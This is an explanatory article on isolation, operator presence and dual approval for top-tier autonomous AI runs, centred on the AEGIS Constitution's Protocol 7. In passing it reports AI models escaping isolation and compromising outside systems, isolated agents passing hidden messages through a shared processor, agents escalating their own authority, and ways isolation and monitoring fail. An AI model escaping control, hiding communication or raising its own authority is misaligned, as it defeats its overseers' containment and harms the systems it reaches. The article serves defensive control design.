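# Isolation and operator presence for high-risk autonomous AI runs

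## What the requirement says and where it comes from

Isolation and operator presence are two safety conditions for the riskiest work that an artificial intelligence (AI) system does on its own. Isolation keeps the system from reaching other computers while it works. Operator presence means that a person stays at the controls throughout, able to see what the system is doing and to stop it. This pair of conditions, as worded below, comes from the AEGIS Constitution, a set of rules for AI systems that an open-source project published in March 2026.

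Suppose a power company wants to test whether an AI system can repair faults in the software that opens and closes breakers on its grid. The engineers copy the software onto a separate server and give the AI administrator rights over the copy, so it can change any setting, delete any file and create user accounts. They expect the job to take nine hours. The copy may well still hold passwords and network addresses that work on the real grid. What must the company have in place before the job starts?

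### Agents, runs and boundaries

A language model on its own takes in and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when engineers connect it to tools, which are programs that can run a command, open a file or send a request over a network. The model outputs a request for a tool, the surrounding software runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. This cycle can repeat without human involvement until the task ends or somebody stops it, so the agent can act on a misreading before anyone has checked it. The AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Manifesto* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent assigned to clean up old user records interprets "old" too broadly and deletes accounts that people still use.

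A run is one bounded period of such work. The *AEGIS Constitution* (AEGIS Initiative, 2026) requires whoever sets up a run to declare beforehand the objective, the systems and data within reach, the permitted tools, the data-handling rules, and the conditions for ending the run. The power company might name breaker faults as the objective, the copy as the only system within reach, a command line and a text editor as the tools, a ban on moving data off the server, and 6 a.m. as the latest finish time. A vague entry such as "access necessary data" does not meet the requirement because no software could check an action against it.

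A declared limit needs something to enforce it, and teams commonly start with a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can read, change and contact. But a sandbox is software, and software has faults, so there is good reason to put a second boundary around the whole machine.

The company can create that second boundary through network isolation or physical isolation. In network isolation, it uses configuration, software or network equipment, such as a firewall rule, to block the server from communicating with other networks, though the cable may still be in place. In physical isolation, it leaves no cable or radio link between the hardware and anything outside. This separation is called an air gap, and data cross it only on media that a person carries.

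People use "air gap" loosely, sometimes for physical disconnection only and sometimes for logical isolation as well. When several hundred scientists called in October 2026 for air-gapping AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* explained the term as a measure that isolates a computer "physically or logically". UA.News' *More than 200 experts urge isolating cyber-capable AI models from the internet* described the same proposal as physical disconnection. Anyone who hears that a system has an air gap should therefore ask whether it was unplugged or only configured to be isolated.

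The operator is the person who watches the run and has the authority and means to stop it. A manager who approves the run and then leaves does not count, nor does a technician who can watch the run but must call someone before stopping it.

### Six threat levels

The central idea of AEGIS (Architectural Enforcement & Governance of Intelligent Systems) is to put checking software between the agent and every machine the agent could affect. When the agent proposes an action, the software allows it, refuses it, passes it up to a human or asks for confirmation. How strictly it treats the action depends on a threat level, which must be determined before the action begins. AEGIS Initiative's *Article IV — Oversight Before Autonomy* names the six levels, and the Constitution adds detail about the lowest and the highest.

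| Level | Name | What it allows or demands |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Advisory | The agent gives advice and changes nothing |
| 1 | Structured | Automated checks are enough |
| 2 | Execution | The agent uses tools within declared limits, with conditions for undoing the work |
| 3 | External | The agent may reach beyond its sandbox once a human has approved |
| 4 | Authority | Two people must approve, and every step must be traceable |
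| 5 | Detached Execution | Two people must approve, the system must be in isolation, and an operator must be present |

Detached Execution is the top tier of this scheme. AEGIS Initiative reserves it for runs in which a system may touch infrastructure where mistakes have serious consequences, may take actions that are hard to reverse, and holds authority that is hard to revoke once used. An agent cannot promote itself to this tier. Moving up requires a formal request and human approval, in the order that AEGIS Initiative's *Protocol 3 — Threat Escalation Protocol* sets out.

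The agent can work outside its sandbox at Level 3, but it must be isolated again at Level 5, the highest level. Level 4 already requires two approvers, so Level 5 adds the requirements for isolation and an operator who is present during the run.

### The six conditions of Protocol 7

The rule for Level 5 is in AEGIS Initiative's *Protocol 7 — Isolation Protocol*. All six of its conditions must hold before the agent takes any action. We assume here that the power company has put its run in the top tier.

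1. **Confirmed isolation.** The company must establish physical or network isolation and confirm that it is in effect. A diagram showing that the server ought to have no outside connection is not a confirmation.
2. **Operator presence.** A human operator must be present, "physically or virtually", for the whole run. Being there for the approval and absent afterwards does not satisfy the condition.
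3. **Dual control.** Two people must approve the run independently of each other.
4. **A record of the prior state.** Immediately before isolation, the company must save and verify what AEGIS Initiative calls a State Dump. This captures the state of governance: which version of the rules applies, at what threat level, on whose authority and within what limits.
5. **A working audit channel.** The company must check that the system can write its log inside the isolated environment. If it cannot, the run may not start.
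6. **A rollback plan.** A written plan must give the conditions for halting the run whether or not the task is finished, the steps for restoring the earlier state, and the person with authority to order it.

Conditions 4 and 6 are easy to confuse, but a record of rules and permissions cannot restore a configuration file that the agent has deleted. To carry out its rollback plan, the power company would also need a tested, ordinary backup of the server, taken before the run starts. It should not assume that a State Dump provides one.

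For each run, the audit log must record, among other things, every tool the agent called, the inputs and outputs of each call, and the decision that allowed each action. Nobody may edit an entry afterwards. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, a short string computed from that entry's text, so checking the hashes reveals whether an entry has been deleted or altered.

AEGIS Initiative gives separate reasons for isolation, presence and dual control. Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. At lower levels, the checking software is the main barrier between the agent and other machines, so a fault in it could let the agent act on systems outside the task. If the server is cut off, the same fault damages only the server, and the agent can't reach the real grid even if it finds a password that would have worked there.

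An operator's presence addresses risks that isolation does not. The agent still has administrator rights inside the boundary, and it could spend eight hours wrecking the copy or pursuing a task the engineers didn't set. An operator can notice this and stop the agent. Isolation is still necessary because an operator could not retrieve data that had already left the building.

Dual control guards against error earlier, when somebody decides that the run should happen. AEGIS Initiative's *Article XI — Escalation Discipline* reasons that a mistake at Level 5 has such serious consequences that the decision should not depend on any one person's judgement. This reasoning does not rest on distrust of the first approver, and the project compares the arrangement to the authorisation of nuclear launches and large financial transactions.

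Two of the rules leave no discretion. If the company cannot fully isolate the environment from its production systems (the ones doing real work), the run does not go ahead. If isolation fails during the run, the run must halt immediately. To follow the second rule, a person or a system must be able to detect a failure at any moment in the nine-hour run.

The first rule requires a system to be cut off from production, but the system is at Level 5 because it touches high-consequence infrastructure. One way to reconcile the two is to have the agent work on a copy. Another is to draw the boundary around both the agent and the one installation it is to work on, shutting out everything else. Neither works for an agent that has to act across a live, connected grid, so Protocol 7, read literally, forbids that run. Its drafters may have intended this, since AEGIS Initiative writes that it deliberately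 made Level 5 hard to authorise and expects the vast majority of operations never to reach it.

### Two places where the wording is loose

Both of the headline conditions contain an "or", and in each case the alternatives differ in strength.

"Physical or network isolation" is the more serious of the two. Network isolation holds only as long as every relevant setting is right. In September 2026, for example, a model in training got out of its offline environment through an error in the service that looks up internet addresses, according to OpenAI's account as quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Physical isolation can also fail, since someone can plug in a cable, but a wrong firewall rule cannot open a connection when the hardware for it is missing. Protocol 7 accepts either kind, so a team can comply in full with the weaker one, even though AEGIS Initiative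 calls isolation a yes-or-no requirement that no reduced version can meet.

The other loose phrase is "physically or virtually", which describes how the operator may be present. An operator beside the server can unplug it, but a remote operator depends on a connection. If the connection drops, the run continues unwatched unless the company has arranged for it to stop.

The two choices also constrain each other. An operator at home cannot watch or halt a machine that has no outside link, so physical isolation in effect requires the operator to be on site, or at least at a console on the same closed network. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would likewise mean stationing research teams at them. Network isolation allows for a remote operator, but the operator's connection then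 becomes a permitted channel, a route across the boundary that the company deliberately leaves open. Because this channel must carry information out and commands in, it should be well guarded.

A firewalled server with an engineer watching from home therefore meets the wording of both conditions, and so does a server unplugged from the network in a locked room with the operator next to it. Few engineers would call these setups equally safe. The power company should record which kind of isolation it used and where the operator sat, because a later reviewer could learn very little from "isolated, operator present".

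A smaller inconsistency concerns the number of operators. The Constitution's summary of the threat levels lists "dual-control operator presence" at Level 5, which could mean two operators at the post. Protocol 7 requires two approvers and "a human operator". It is more detailed than the summary, so it is probably the better guide to what the drafters meant.

### Who stands behind it

AEGIS Initiative, which describes itself as an independent open-source project, publishes the Constitution and signs its documents together with a company, AEGIS Operations LLC. Kenneth Tannenbaum is the listed author of its technical papers. The licence lets anyone reuse the text. AEGIS Initiative's *Preamble* calls the commitments "architectural requirements" and declares anything that contradicts them non-compliant, but the Constitution is a proposal and binds only those who agree to it. It has no legal force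 and is not an industry standard.

Nor is there any public sign, as of November 2026, that an organisation outside the project has adopted it. The project's own papers point the same way:

- AEGIS Initiative's *AEGIS Roadmap* (2026), a draft from March, scheduled the push for adoption to begin in the last quarter of 2026, with a target of ten or more working deployments, and rated a lack of early adopters as a critical risk.
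- AEGIS Initiative's *Deployment Guide* carries a notice that the hosted service and the deployment software are not yet available.
- Tannenbaum (2026), in *Cross-Cutting Runtime Enforcement for Agentic AI*, presents the existing software as a reference implementation, meaning a worked example for others to build on, and not as a production system.
- Tannenbaum (2026), in *RFC-0005*, concedes that no test suite exists for checking whether a deployment meets the Constitution, so that users certify themselves.

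The project's own activity does not show that others have adopted it. AEGIS Initiative has submitted an example to a Microsoft toolkit for governing agents and lists an air-gapped deployment pattern of its own design. In March 2026 it sent a position statement to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. AEGIS Initiative (2026) reports that the statement is on file there, which shows only that NIST received it. *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS*, from the research firm Forrester, describes a different framework with the same name.

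The text is also new. AEGIS Initiative's *Amendments* (2026) dates the first version to 5 March 2026 and version 0.2.0, the one described here, to 15 March, although the PDF of version 0.2.0 is dated 21 March. The two versions are listed ten days apart and differ by three articles, although the amendment rules call for at least thirty days of public comment on any substantive change. AEGIS Initiative's *The AEGIS Constitution* also lists a version numbered 26.03.22 as the initial public release. A company that writes Protocol 7 into its own procedures should copy out the wording it means, because a reference to "AEGIS" alone could come to refer to a different text.

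The Constitution has so little standing that it is useful mainly for its checklist, Protocol 7. The protocol fits on a page, and a team can check a planned run against it without using any other part of AEGIS.

Leading developers moved towards parts of the same rule in 2026. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it trains its most advanced models with no live internet access. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI first made the change public, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI has gone less far than Protocol 7 on human presence, which the protocol requires from the start of a run to the finish. Automated monitors watch OpenAI's training runs and alert human responders when something looks wrong, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens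 AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

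## Deciding that a run belongs in the top tier, and approving it

Before the power company can apply Protocol 7, somebody has to decide that its run belongs in the top tier. Under AEGIS Initiative's *Principle 2 — Explicit Threat Classification*, a run's threat level determines which systems the agent may touch, whether it must be cut off from production, how closely people review its actions and how detailed the log must be. If the company picks the wrong level, the checking software will apply rules meant for a different kind of run.

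### Five questions about the run

1. What can it reach? The company should list every machine, account and network that the agent could get to, including through passwords left on the copy.
2. Can people undo its effects? An engineer can reset a changed setting, but nobody can take back an email or a power cut.
3. What authority does it hold? An agent with administrator rights can create further accounts, and those may go on working after the company withdraws the original rights.
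4. How good is the model at attacking computer systems?
5. Has anyone switched off its normal safeguards? Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add filters around them. Testers sometimes remove these protections to find out the worst the model could do.

The first three questions follow AEGIS Initiative's description of Level 5. AEGIS Initiative lists reach, irreversibility and authority together, but doesn't say whether one of them is enough for Level 5. It also insists that a threat level is not a risk score, so the level can't be set by adding up points.

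An incident in July 2026 shows why the fifth question matters. OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced safeguards so that the test would show their full ability. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

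A run should be classified as if its isolation had already failed. Otherwise, a team could argue that a well-isolated run can reach almost nothing, and so falls below the top tier and does not need isolation. The AEGIS workflow supports this approach, since it sets the threat level before anyone assesses the isolation. The power company's run therefore belongs at Level 5, even though the agent works on a copy, because the copy may hold passwords to the real grid.

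### Classifying the action, the autonomy or the model

AEGIS classifies what the agent is going to do. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, grades an agent's autonomy in levels, according to how far it acts without a person deciding. OpenAI sets thresholds for a model's capabilities, regardless of the task it is doing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyberattack ability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. A High model needs safeguards against misuse before release, while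 a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in its then-unreleased model Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. For models at least as capable as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was already monitoring training runs and evaluations that used tools. It extended this monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI later classed Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold, according to SC Media's *OpenAI’s Astra restrictions are another warning shot for security teams*.

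The table covers three runs. The power company's agent repairs breaker software for nine hours, using a model well below Critical. A library's agent corrects catalogue records every night with nobody watching, and the library keeps the previous version of each record. An OpenAI engineer asks Astra to tidy up a short script in a sandbox and approves each command before it runs. None of the three organisations has classified these runs, so the table shows how their schemes would probably apply.

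| Run | By action (AEGIS) | By autonomy (Cloud Security Alliance) | By model (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker repair | Level 5, the top tier | High | Below Critical |
| Library catalogue | Level 2 | Very high | Below Critical |
| Script clean-up with Astra | Level 2 | Low | Critical, strictest rules |

The library run is the easiest disagreement to settle. A bad correction might go unnoticed for weeks, but a librarian could restore the old record in a minute. Isolation would cut the agent off from the catalogue and prevent very little harm. AEGIS Initiative warns that heavy oversight of routine work creates friction, which encourages people to get around the rules. So autonomy alone is a poor reason to put a run in the top tier, because it indicates how long a mistake could go uncorrected but little about how bad the mistake would be.

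The script is harder to classify, because the strictest rules look excessive for a trivial task in which a person approves every command, yet the run may be able to reach more machines than its list shows. That list assumes that the sandbox works. If a model can find flaws that nobody knew about, it may also be able to reach whatever lies behind the sandbox. Being able to attack doesn't mean that Astra is inclined to, and it might tidy up a million scripts without attacking anything. OpenAI required stricter security and monitoring for such work, but did not require a person to watch each run from start to finish. That seems a sensible middle course for small tasks.

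Classifying by model alone would be worse, because it would miss the breaker repair. A mediocre model with administrator rights can still delete the wrong file. Classifying by model would also have missed the July incident, since no earlier OpenAI model had reached Critical and OpenAI says Astra was not involved. OpenAI's current rules are broader than its threshold. They apply its strictest security safeguards to all cyber-related work, including work with other models.

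A team that wants a single rule can first set the run's tier by the action and its consequences. It should then move the run up if the model is at or near Critical, or if someone has switched off its safeguards.

AEGIS refuses a run if nobody can establish its level. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as enough reason to bring in stricter controls. OpenAI's approach is easier to work with, since the team can carry on once it meets the stricter rules.

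### The six steps of escalation

An AEGIS run starts at a lower threat level and moves up through a formal change called escalation. AEGIS Initiative requires six steps for escalation, in a fixed order. Suppose the power company's agent has been reading fault reports at Level 2, and the engineers now want it to make repairs.

1. **Explicit request.** Somebody formally asks for Level 5. The agent itself may submit the request, but the software must not infer one from what the agent is trying to do. If the agent proposes a repair that Level 2 does not allow, the software refuses the action and leaves the level where it was.
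2. **Reclassification.** The checking software records the new level, so that it will judge later actions against the right rules.
3. **Approval.** Two people with enough authority must each say yes. AEGIS Initiative's *Article IV — Human Oversight* requires that they see who is asking, what ability the agent wants, a risk score, the rules that applied and a reference to the log. If nobody answers in time, the request fails.
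4. **Isolation assessment.** The company works out what isolation the run needs, whether it can provide it, and writes down the answer.
5. **Resetting the limits.** The company replaces the Level 2 limits with new ones. For this run, they might grant administrator rights on one named server until 6 a.m. and nothing anywhere else.
6. **State record and audit preparation.** The company saves the State Dump and checks that the log works. Only then may it start the run, provided that the rest of Protocol 7 is also in place.

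The approvers decide at step 3, but the power company does not assess the isolation until step 4 or set the final limits until step 5. Read literally, the protocol allows two people to approve a run without knowing how the company will contain it. The company can avoid this by drafting the isolation assessment and the new limits before step 3 and giving both to the approvers. If either changes afterwards, the approvers should decide again.

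AEGIS Initiative's *Principle 8 — Escalation Discipline* specifies that failed requests are "denied, not deferred", which removes the temptation to treat a run as approved apart from one outstanding detail. Managers cannot waive a failed check either. AEGIS Initiative's *Article V — Deny by Default* treats a missing log or an unverified identity as a fault to investigate, and requires the software to record which check failed, along with the expected and actual results.

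### Why the agent cannot promote itself

AEGIS Initiative treats an agent's assessment that it needs a higher level as only a proposal until a person with authority has approved it. The obvious argument for letting the agent raise its own level is that it often knows best, since it has read the fault reports and may have discovered at 3 a.m. that the repair needs rights it lacks. AEGIS Initiative concedes that an agent in this position is probably right, but still requires approval.

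That rule is needed for the times when the agent is wrong. An agent that has misunderstood its task will probably also misjudge how much authority the task needs, because both conclusions come from the same reasoning. If it can raise its own authority, the limit fails in the cases the company set it for. This is harder to catch when the increases are small. AEGIS Initiative describes a system that raises its level in small steps, with a plausible reason for each, until it holds authority its designers never intended.

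Requiring approval causes delays. If a correct request arrives at 3 a.m. while the approvers are asleep, it fails, and the repair waits until morning. The company can reduce these delays by keeping two approvers on call. If it instead lets the agent proceed after a timeout, it effectively lets the agent promote itself whenever people are busy.

### Why infeasible isolation means refusal

Some engineers will object to the all-or-nothing rule on isolation, arguing that blocking nine of ten network routes must be better than blocking none.

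Partial isolation helps, but it doesn't let the approvers identify the worst case, which they need to make their decision. With full isolation, the worst case is the loss of one server, and they can decide whether the repair is worth that risk. If one route to the real grid stays open, the worst case depends on what the agent finds at the other end, and only the checking software can stop it. A strict rule also spares the team an argument over how much isolation is enough, which they would probably have late and under pressure to start.

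AEGIS Initiative bases refusal on fail-safe design, the engineering principle that a system should default to whichever state prevents harm when the right action is unclear. For most runs, that means doing nothing, but on a grid with a live fault, doing nothing could leave a town without power. Human engineers can still make the repair by hand if the agent's run is refused, so a company that relies on agents for urgent repairs should make sure its engineers still know how.

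### Two approvers, and what makes them independent

AEGIS Initiative's comparison with nuclear launches is only half right. The American two-person rule covers the people who handle and fire nuclear weapons, but the US president can order a launch alone. Under the rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two authorised people must be there, and each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrongly. In Minuteman launch centres, two officers must turn keys at the same time, at switches too far apart for one person to work.

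The power company can still learn from the two-person rule. A second person adds protection only if that person could spot a mistake, so a finance director who signs whatever the engineers send adds little.

A closer precedent is dual authorization, a control in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for American federal computer systems. The organisation chooses certain powerful commands, and the system will not carry them out until two authorised people have approved. NIST presents this mainly as a defence against insiders who abuse their access, and suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to consider the danger of waiting for a second approval when public safety needs an immediate response. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies a similar idea to remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match separately before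 anyone acts on it.

To guard against honest mistakes as well as malice, a company has to care about what the two approvers know. Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each approver wrongly accepts 10% of bad requests. Out of 1,000 bad requests, the first approver lets through 100. If the second makes mistakes independently, that person lets through 10% of those 100, so only 10 bad requests get past both. This is 1% of the original 1,000:

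0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

The second 0.10 is correct only if the approvers' mistakes have nothing to do with each other. What matters is how often the second approver accepts a bad request *that the first has already accepted*. Suppose both read the same briefing, and it fails to mention that the copy still holds working passwords. The omission that misled the first approver will probably mislead the second. If it does so nine times in ten, the result is:

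0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09

Now 90 bad requests get through, compared with 100 with a single approver, so doubling the work has removed only a tenth of the errors.

Complacency can do similar damage without a shared briefing. If each approver relaxes because the other will also check, and each accepts 30% of bad requests as a result, the two together accept 9% even when their mistakes are independent, which is barely better than one careful person.

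Two approvers will also turn away more legitimate requests than one would. If each independently refuses 10% of them, both will approve only 81%, so the company will turn away 19% at the first attempt. This is another reason to keep the top tier small.

AEGIS gives every reviewer the same information from the same software, which makes independent review harder than it needs to be. The power company should give its approvers different sources. One could read the request and the draft limits, while the other could log in to the copied server and look for passwords, network routes and accounts that the request doesn't mention. Each should decide before learning the other's decision, and the agent should not write the briefing for either.

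### A rollback plan that someone can use

Protocol 7 calls for a written rollback plan, but a vague one would satisfy its wording. For example, "Halt if the agent behaves unexpectedly" would qualify, even though the operator would have to decide during the run, possibly in the middle of the night, what counts as unexpected.

OpenAI has published a better example of a stop condition. When its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This works because it sets a deadline and specifies what happens if the evidence is unclear, so nobody has to prove that something has gone wrong before stopping the run.

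Thirty minutes would be too long for the breaker repair, since an agent with administrator rights can do a lot in that time. OpenAI's teams may have to come from elsewhere, while the power company's operator is already watching. The power company could pause the run on any such alert before investigating. OpenAI later proposed alerts that page a person and automatically pause the affected run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

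The rest of the plan should cover:

- who may order a halt, who takes over if that person is unavailable, and which switch or command stops the run;
- where the backup is, and how long it took to restore in a rehearsal;
- what to do if the halt leaves a job half done, with one of two matching settings changed, for instance;
- which effects nobody can reverse, and what the company will do if they happen.

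The backup must be somewhere the agent cannot reach, or an agent that deletes the wrong files may delete their backup too. SP 800-53 addresses this risk with a separate control that requires two people to approve the deletion of backups.

Some effects of a run cannot be rolled back, however good the plan. If data have left the server, the company can delete its own copy but not anyone else's. If the agent has sent a message, somebody may have read it and acted on it. The company can replace an exposed password but cannot undo what someone has already done with it. For these effects, the plan can only describe a response, such as changing every password on the server and warning the people affected. Isolation has to prevent them, and a backup gives little protection when a run's worst effects are all of this kind.

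### How classification and approval go wrong

A team can avoid the top tier by splitting a run into smaller ones, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose the power company schedules one run to list the server's accounts, another to create a new account, and a third to change breaker settings with it. Each run might look like Level 2 on its own form. *Five safe actions can create a forbidden world*, a forum post promoting its writer's own authorisation tool, gives a similar example in which separately harmless actions together move confidential information out of an organisation. The post proposes judging each action by the situation it would produce, given everything that came before. The principle is sound, though the post's evidence is slight and includes a pilot of 24 runs on simulated services.

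AEGIS Initiative has the software block an action that crosses several threat levels without declaring it, but this does not help if a task is split into pieces that each stay within their declared level. The company should therefore classify together all runs that share a target, a set of passwords or a final purpose, even if they happen on different days.

A classification can also go out of date. An engineer might place a run at Level 2 on Monday and add an email tool on Wednesday. The agent can then send messages that nobody can retract, but the run is still recorded as Level 2. Any change to the tools, the passwords, the model or its safeguards should cancel the classification, and the run should go through the whole process again.

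A new assessment of a model can change whether a run is acceptable, even if the run itself stays the same. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra overnight, and then had to pause work that had been acceptable under the previous assessment. Eleven days later, it reported that a significant number of those workloads were still on hold. A company using someone else's model should check the developer's latest assessment on the day of the run, because the one it read when planning may no longer apply.

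AEGIS Initiative expects people to skip steps mainly because of ordinary work pressure, without bad intent. The isolation assessment looks unnecessary when time is short, and a second approval seems insulting when everyone trusts the engineer who is asking. Each omission seems minor, and after a few runs without an accident the shorter procedure becomes normal.

The company cannot learn this from a full set of signatures, because careless approvers sign too. It could test approvers by occasionally submitting a deliberately faulty request, such as one that leaves out a network route, and stopping it before anything runs. If an approver accepts 6 out of 20, the company can replace the invented 10% with a rough estimate of 30%. It can also count how often both approvers miss the same fault, because the arithmetic depends on that number.

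## Isolating the system: layers and permitted channels

Protocol 7 requires the power company to isolate its server and confirm the isolation, but does not specify how. Engineers usually build isolation in layers, working outwards from the agent's own commands to the walls of the room, so that an agent that gets through one layer still has to get through the next.

The company first has to decide where the model will run. An agent's model and its tools can sit on different machines, and many companies rent a model that runs on its developer's servers. Each step of the run then crosses the boundary twice, because the latest results go out to the model and its next tool request comes back. An air gap would cut that link and stop the agent, so a company that wants one needs a model it can run on its own hardware, such as one with published weights (the numbers a model learns in training). InsiderLLM's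 *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* points out that weights cannot open a network connection. The isolation therefore has to go around the tools. Suppose the power company puts such a model on a second machine in the same room as the copied server, with one cable between them.

### Eight layers, from the inside out

| Layer | What it cuts off | What it leaves open | Who or what could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
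| Restricted process or container | Files, programs and connections outside a set list | The operating system it shares with other programs | An administrator, or a flaw in the operating system |
| Virtual machine | The real machine's operating system | The processor and memory underneath | An administrator of the real machine, or a flaw in the software that separates the two |
| Network rules that deny by default | Every destination not on a list | The listed destinations and whatever they can reach | Anyone who can edit the rules, or a mistake in them |
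| Separate accounts and credentials | Systems that the agent's own account may not use | Misuse of the access it does have | Whoever grants permissions, or a forgotten password |
| Separate hardware | Other work on the same processor | Any cable or radio link | Someone who moves other work onto the machine |
| Removed cables and radios | All ordinary network traffic | Drives that people carry in and out | A person in the room |
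| Locked room | People without a key | Everyone with a key | A keyholder |
| Power cut-off | All further action by the agent | Harm it has already done | Whoever can restore the power |

The innermost layer restricts individual commands on an ordinary computer. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that commands run by Codex, the company's coding agent, can by default change files only in the project folder and cannot use the network, but can read most other files on the machine. OpenAI allows this read access because programming tools depend on files scattered across the disk, and it acknowledges that some of those files may hold keys. It also warns that an agent could alter a program in the project folder that the user's editor later runs outside the sandbox.

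NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists a related control as mandatory, which is to stop the agent from changing configuration files anywhere, because other software often acts on those files outside the sandbox. NVIDIA only recommends blocking reads outside the project folder, but the power company should treat that as mandatory too, since its server may hold working passwords.

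A program in a container can access only the files and processes that engineers have put there. But all the containers on a machine normally share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles requests for files, memory and devices. A flaw in the kernel can let a program escape the container. A container is a poor choice for the breaker repair because an agent with administrator rights can usually make more kinds of request to the kernel than an ordinary program, which gives it more ways to reach such a flaw.

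A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Software called a hypervisor runs it and keeps it separate from the real machine, called the host. The power company's agent can have administrator rights on the virtual machine and none on the host. Several virtual machines may still share one processor. In OpenAI's tests, two agents in separate virtual machines exchanged messages through the processor they shared, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026). Reserving a physical machine for the run removes that route.

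Network rules should block all traffic by default and list the exceptions, because nobody can list every harmful destination in advance. Operators should also check what each exception makes reachable indirectly. If a permitted server fetches web pages on request, for example, the agent can reach the web through it.

These rules are easy to get wrong without noticing. Mark Bartlett, who wrote the InsiderLLM guide for people running models at home, tested several ways to cut an agent off from the network. One setting that was supposed to block the network let everything through. Another rule was meant to restrict only the agent but interfered with every other user's connections. These are one person's tests on his own equipment, but the first result is a good reason to distrust a setting until somebody has tried to get past it.

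### Passwords and accounts

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who is asking for access. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, argues in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026) that an agent should always have its own identity. If it borrows an engineer's login, it can reach everything the engineer can, and nobody can tell their actions apart in the log. When an agent works for one person, each request should carry both the agent's identity and the person's, and succeed only if both have permission.

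Thakker would never give an agent a long-lived secret. He prefers a proxy, a separate program that adds a short-lived credential to each outgoing request, so the agent never sees it. But a proxy that adds credentials to any request will also add them to harmful ones. A password store on the same machine as the agent "hasn't protected the secret, only moved it", he told Help Net Security.

The power company's main problem is the passwords that came with the copy. Engineers can search for and delete them, but they may miss one. It is safer to change the passwords on the real grid after making the copy, so that the copied ones no longer work. If the company cannot do that in time, the approvers should assume that the agent will find a password that works.

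The backup needs its own credentials too. Specialists at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and Amazon's cloud business also advise that nobody should be able to alter the backup, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026).

### Why a missing cable is different

On a firewalled network, as the software vendor VIDIZMO explains, somebody can enable a licence check or a model download by adding a rule.

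An engineer can change a rule with just an instruction, but so can a faulty update, a script that restores old settings, or an agent that has obtained the right password. The change may take less than a second, and the server looks the same afterwards. Reconnecting a missing cable requires a person in the room with a cable. An agent could still try to persuade somebody to do it, perhaps by reporting that it needs one more file, but that would be slower and much easier to notice.

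The advantage disappears if the company only switches network hardware off. Software can re-enable a wireless card that was disabled in the settings, so an engineer should remove the card. Many servers also contain a small management computer with its own network socket, which lets technicians control the server remotely even when it is turned off. That socket also needs to be empty.

Air gaps can fail in other ways. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks and signals that equipment gives off unintentionally among the routes open to attackers. Somebody has to be listening to pick up those signals, so they are more of a concern for a state laboratory than for one night's work on breaker software. Drives carried into the isolated area are a more likely problem. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, probably reached isolated Iranian uranium centrifuges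 on a USB drive.

The case for physical separation became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions. Cybersecurity experts then argued that such restrictions may no longer be enough for the models with the strongest hacking abilities (Alspach, 2026, *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*).

The locked room protects the cables and sockets from everyone except keyholders, so the list of keyholders should be short and exclude anyone who has no task during the run. Cutting the power works even if every software control has failed, as long as the switch also disconnects any backup battery. Some servers start again as soon as power returns, so an engineer should set this one to stay off.

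Eight layers give less protection if one failure can open several of them. If the same administrator password controls the firewall, the hypervisor and the backup store, an agent that finds it gets through three layers at once. OpenAI now designs its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or another internal network. The power company can check its own design on a diagram by assuming, in turn, that each password and each machine is compromised and tracing what the agent could reach next.

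### Permitted channels

A completely sealed server would be useless, because the breaker software has to get in, the repaired settings have to come out, and people need a log they can read. So the company has to choose its permitted channels deliberately and open each one only for as long as necessary.

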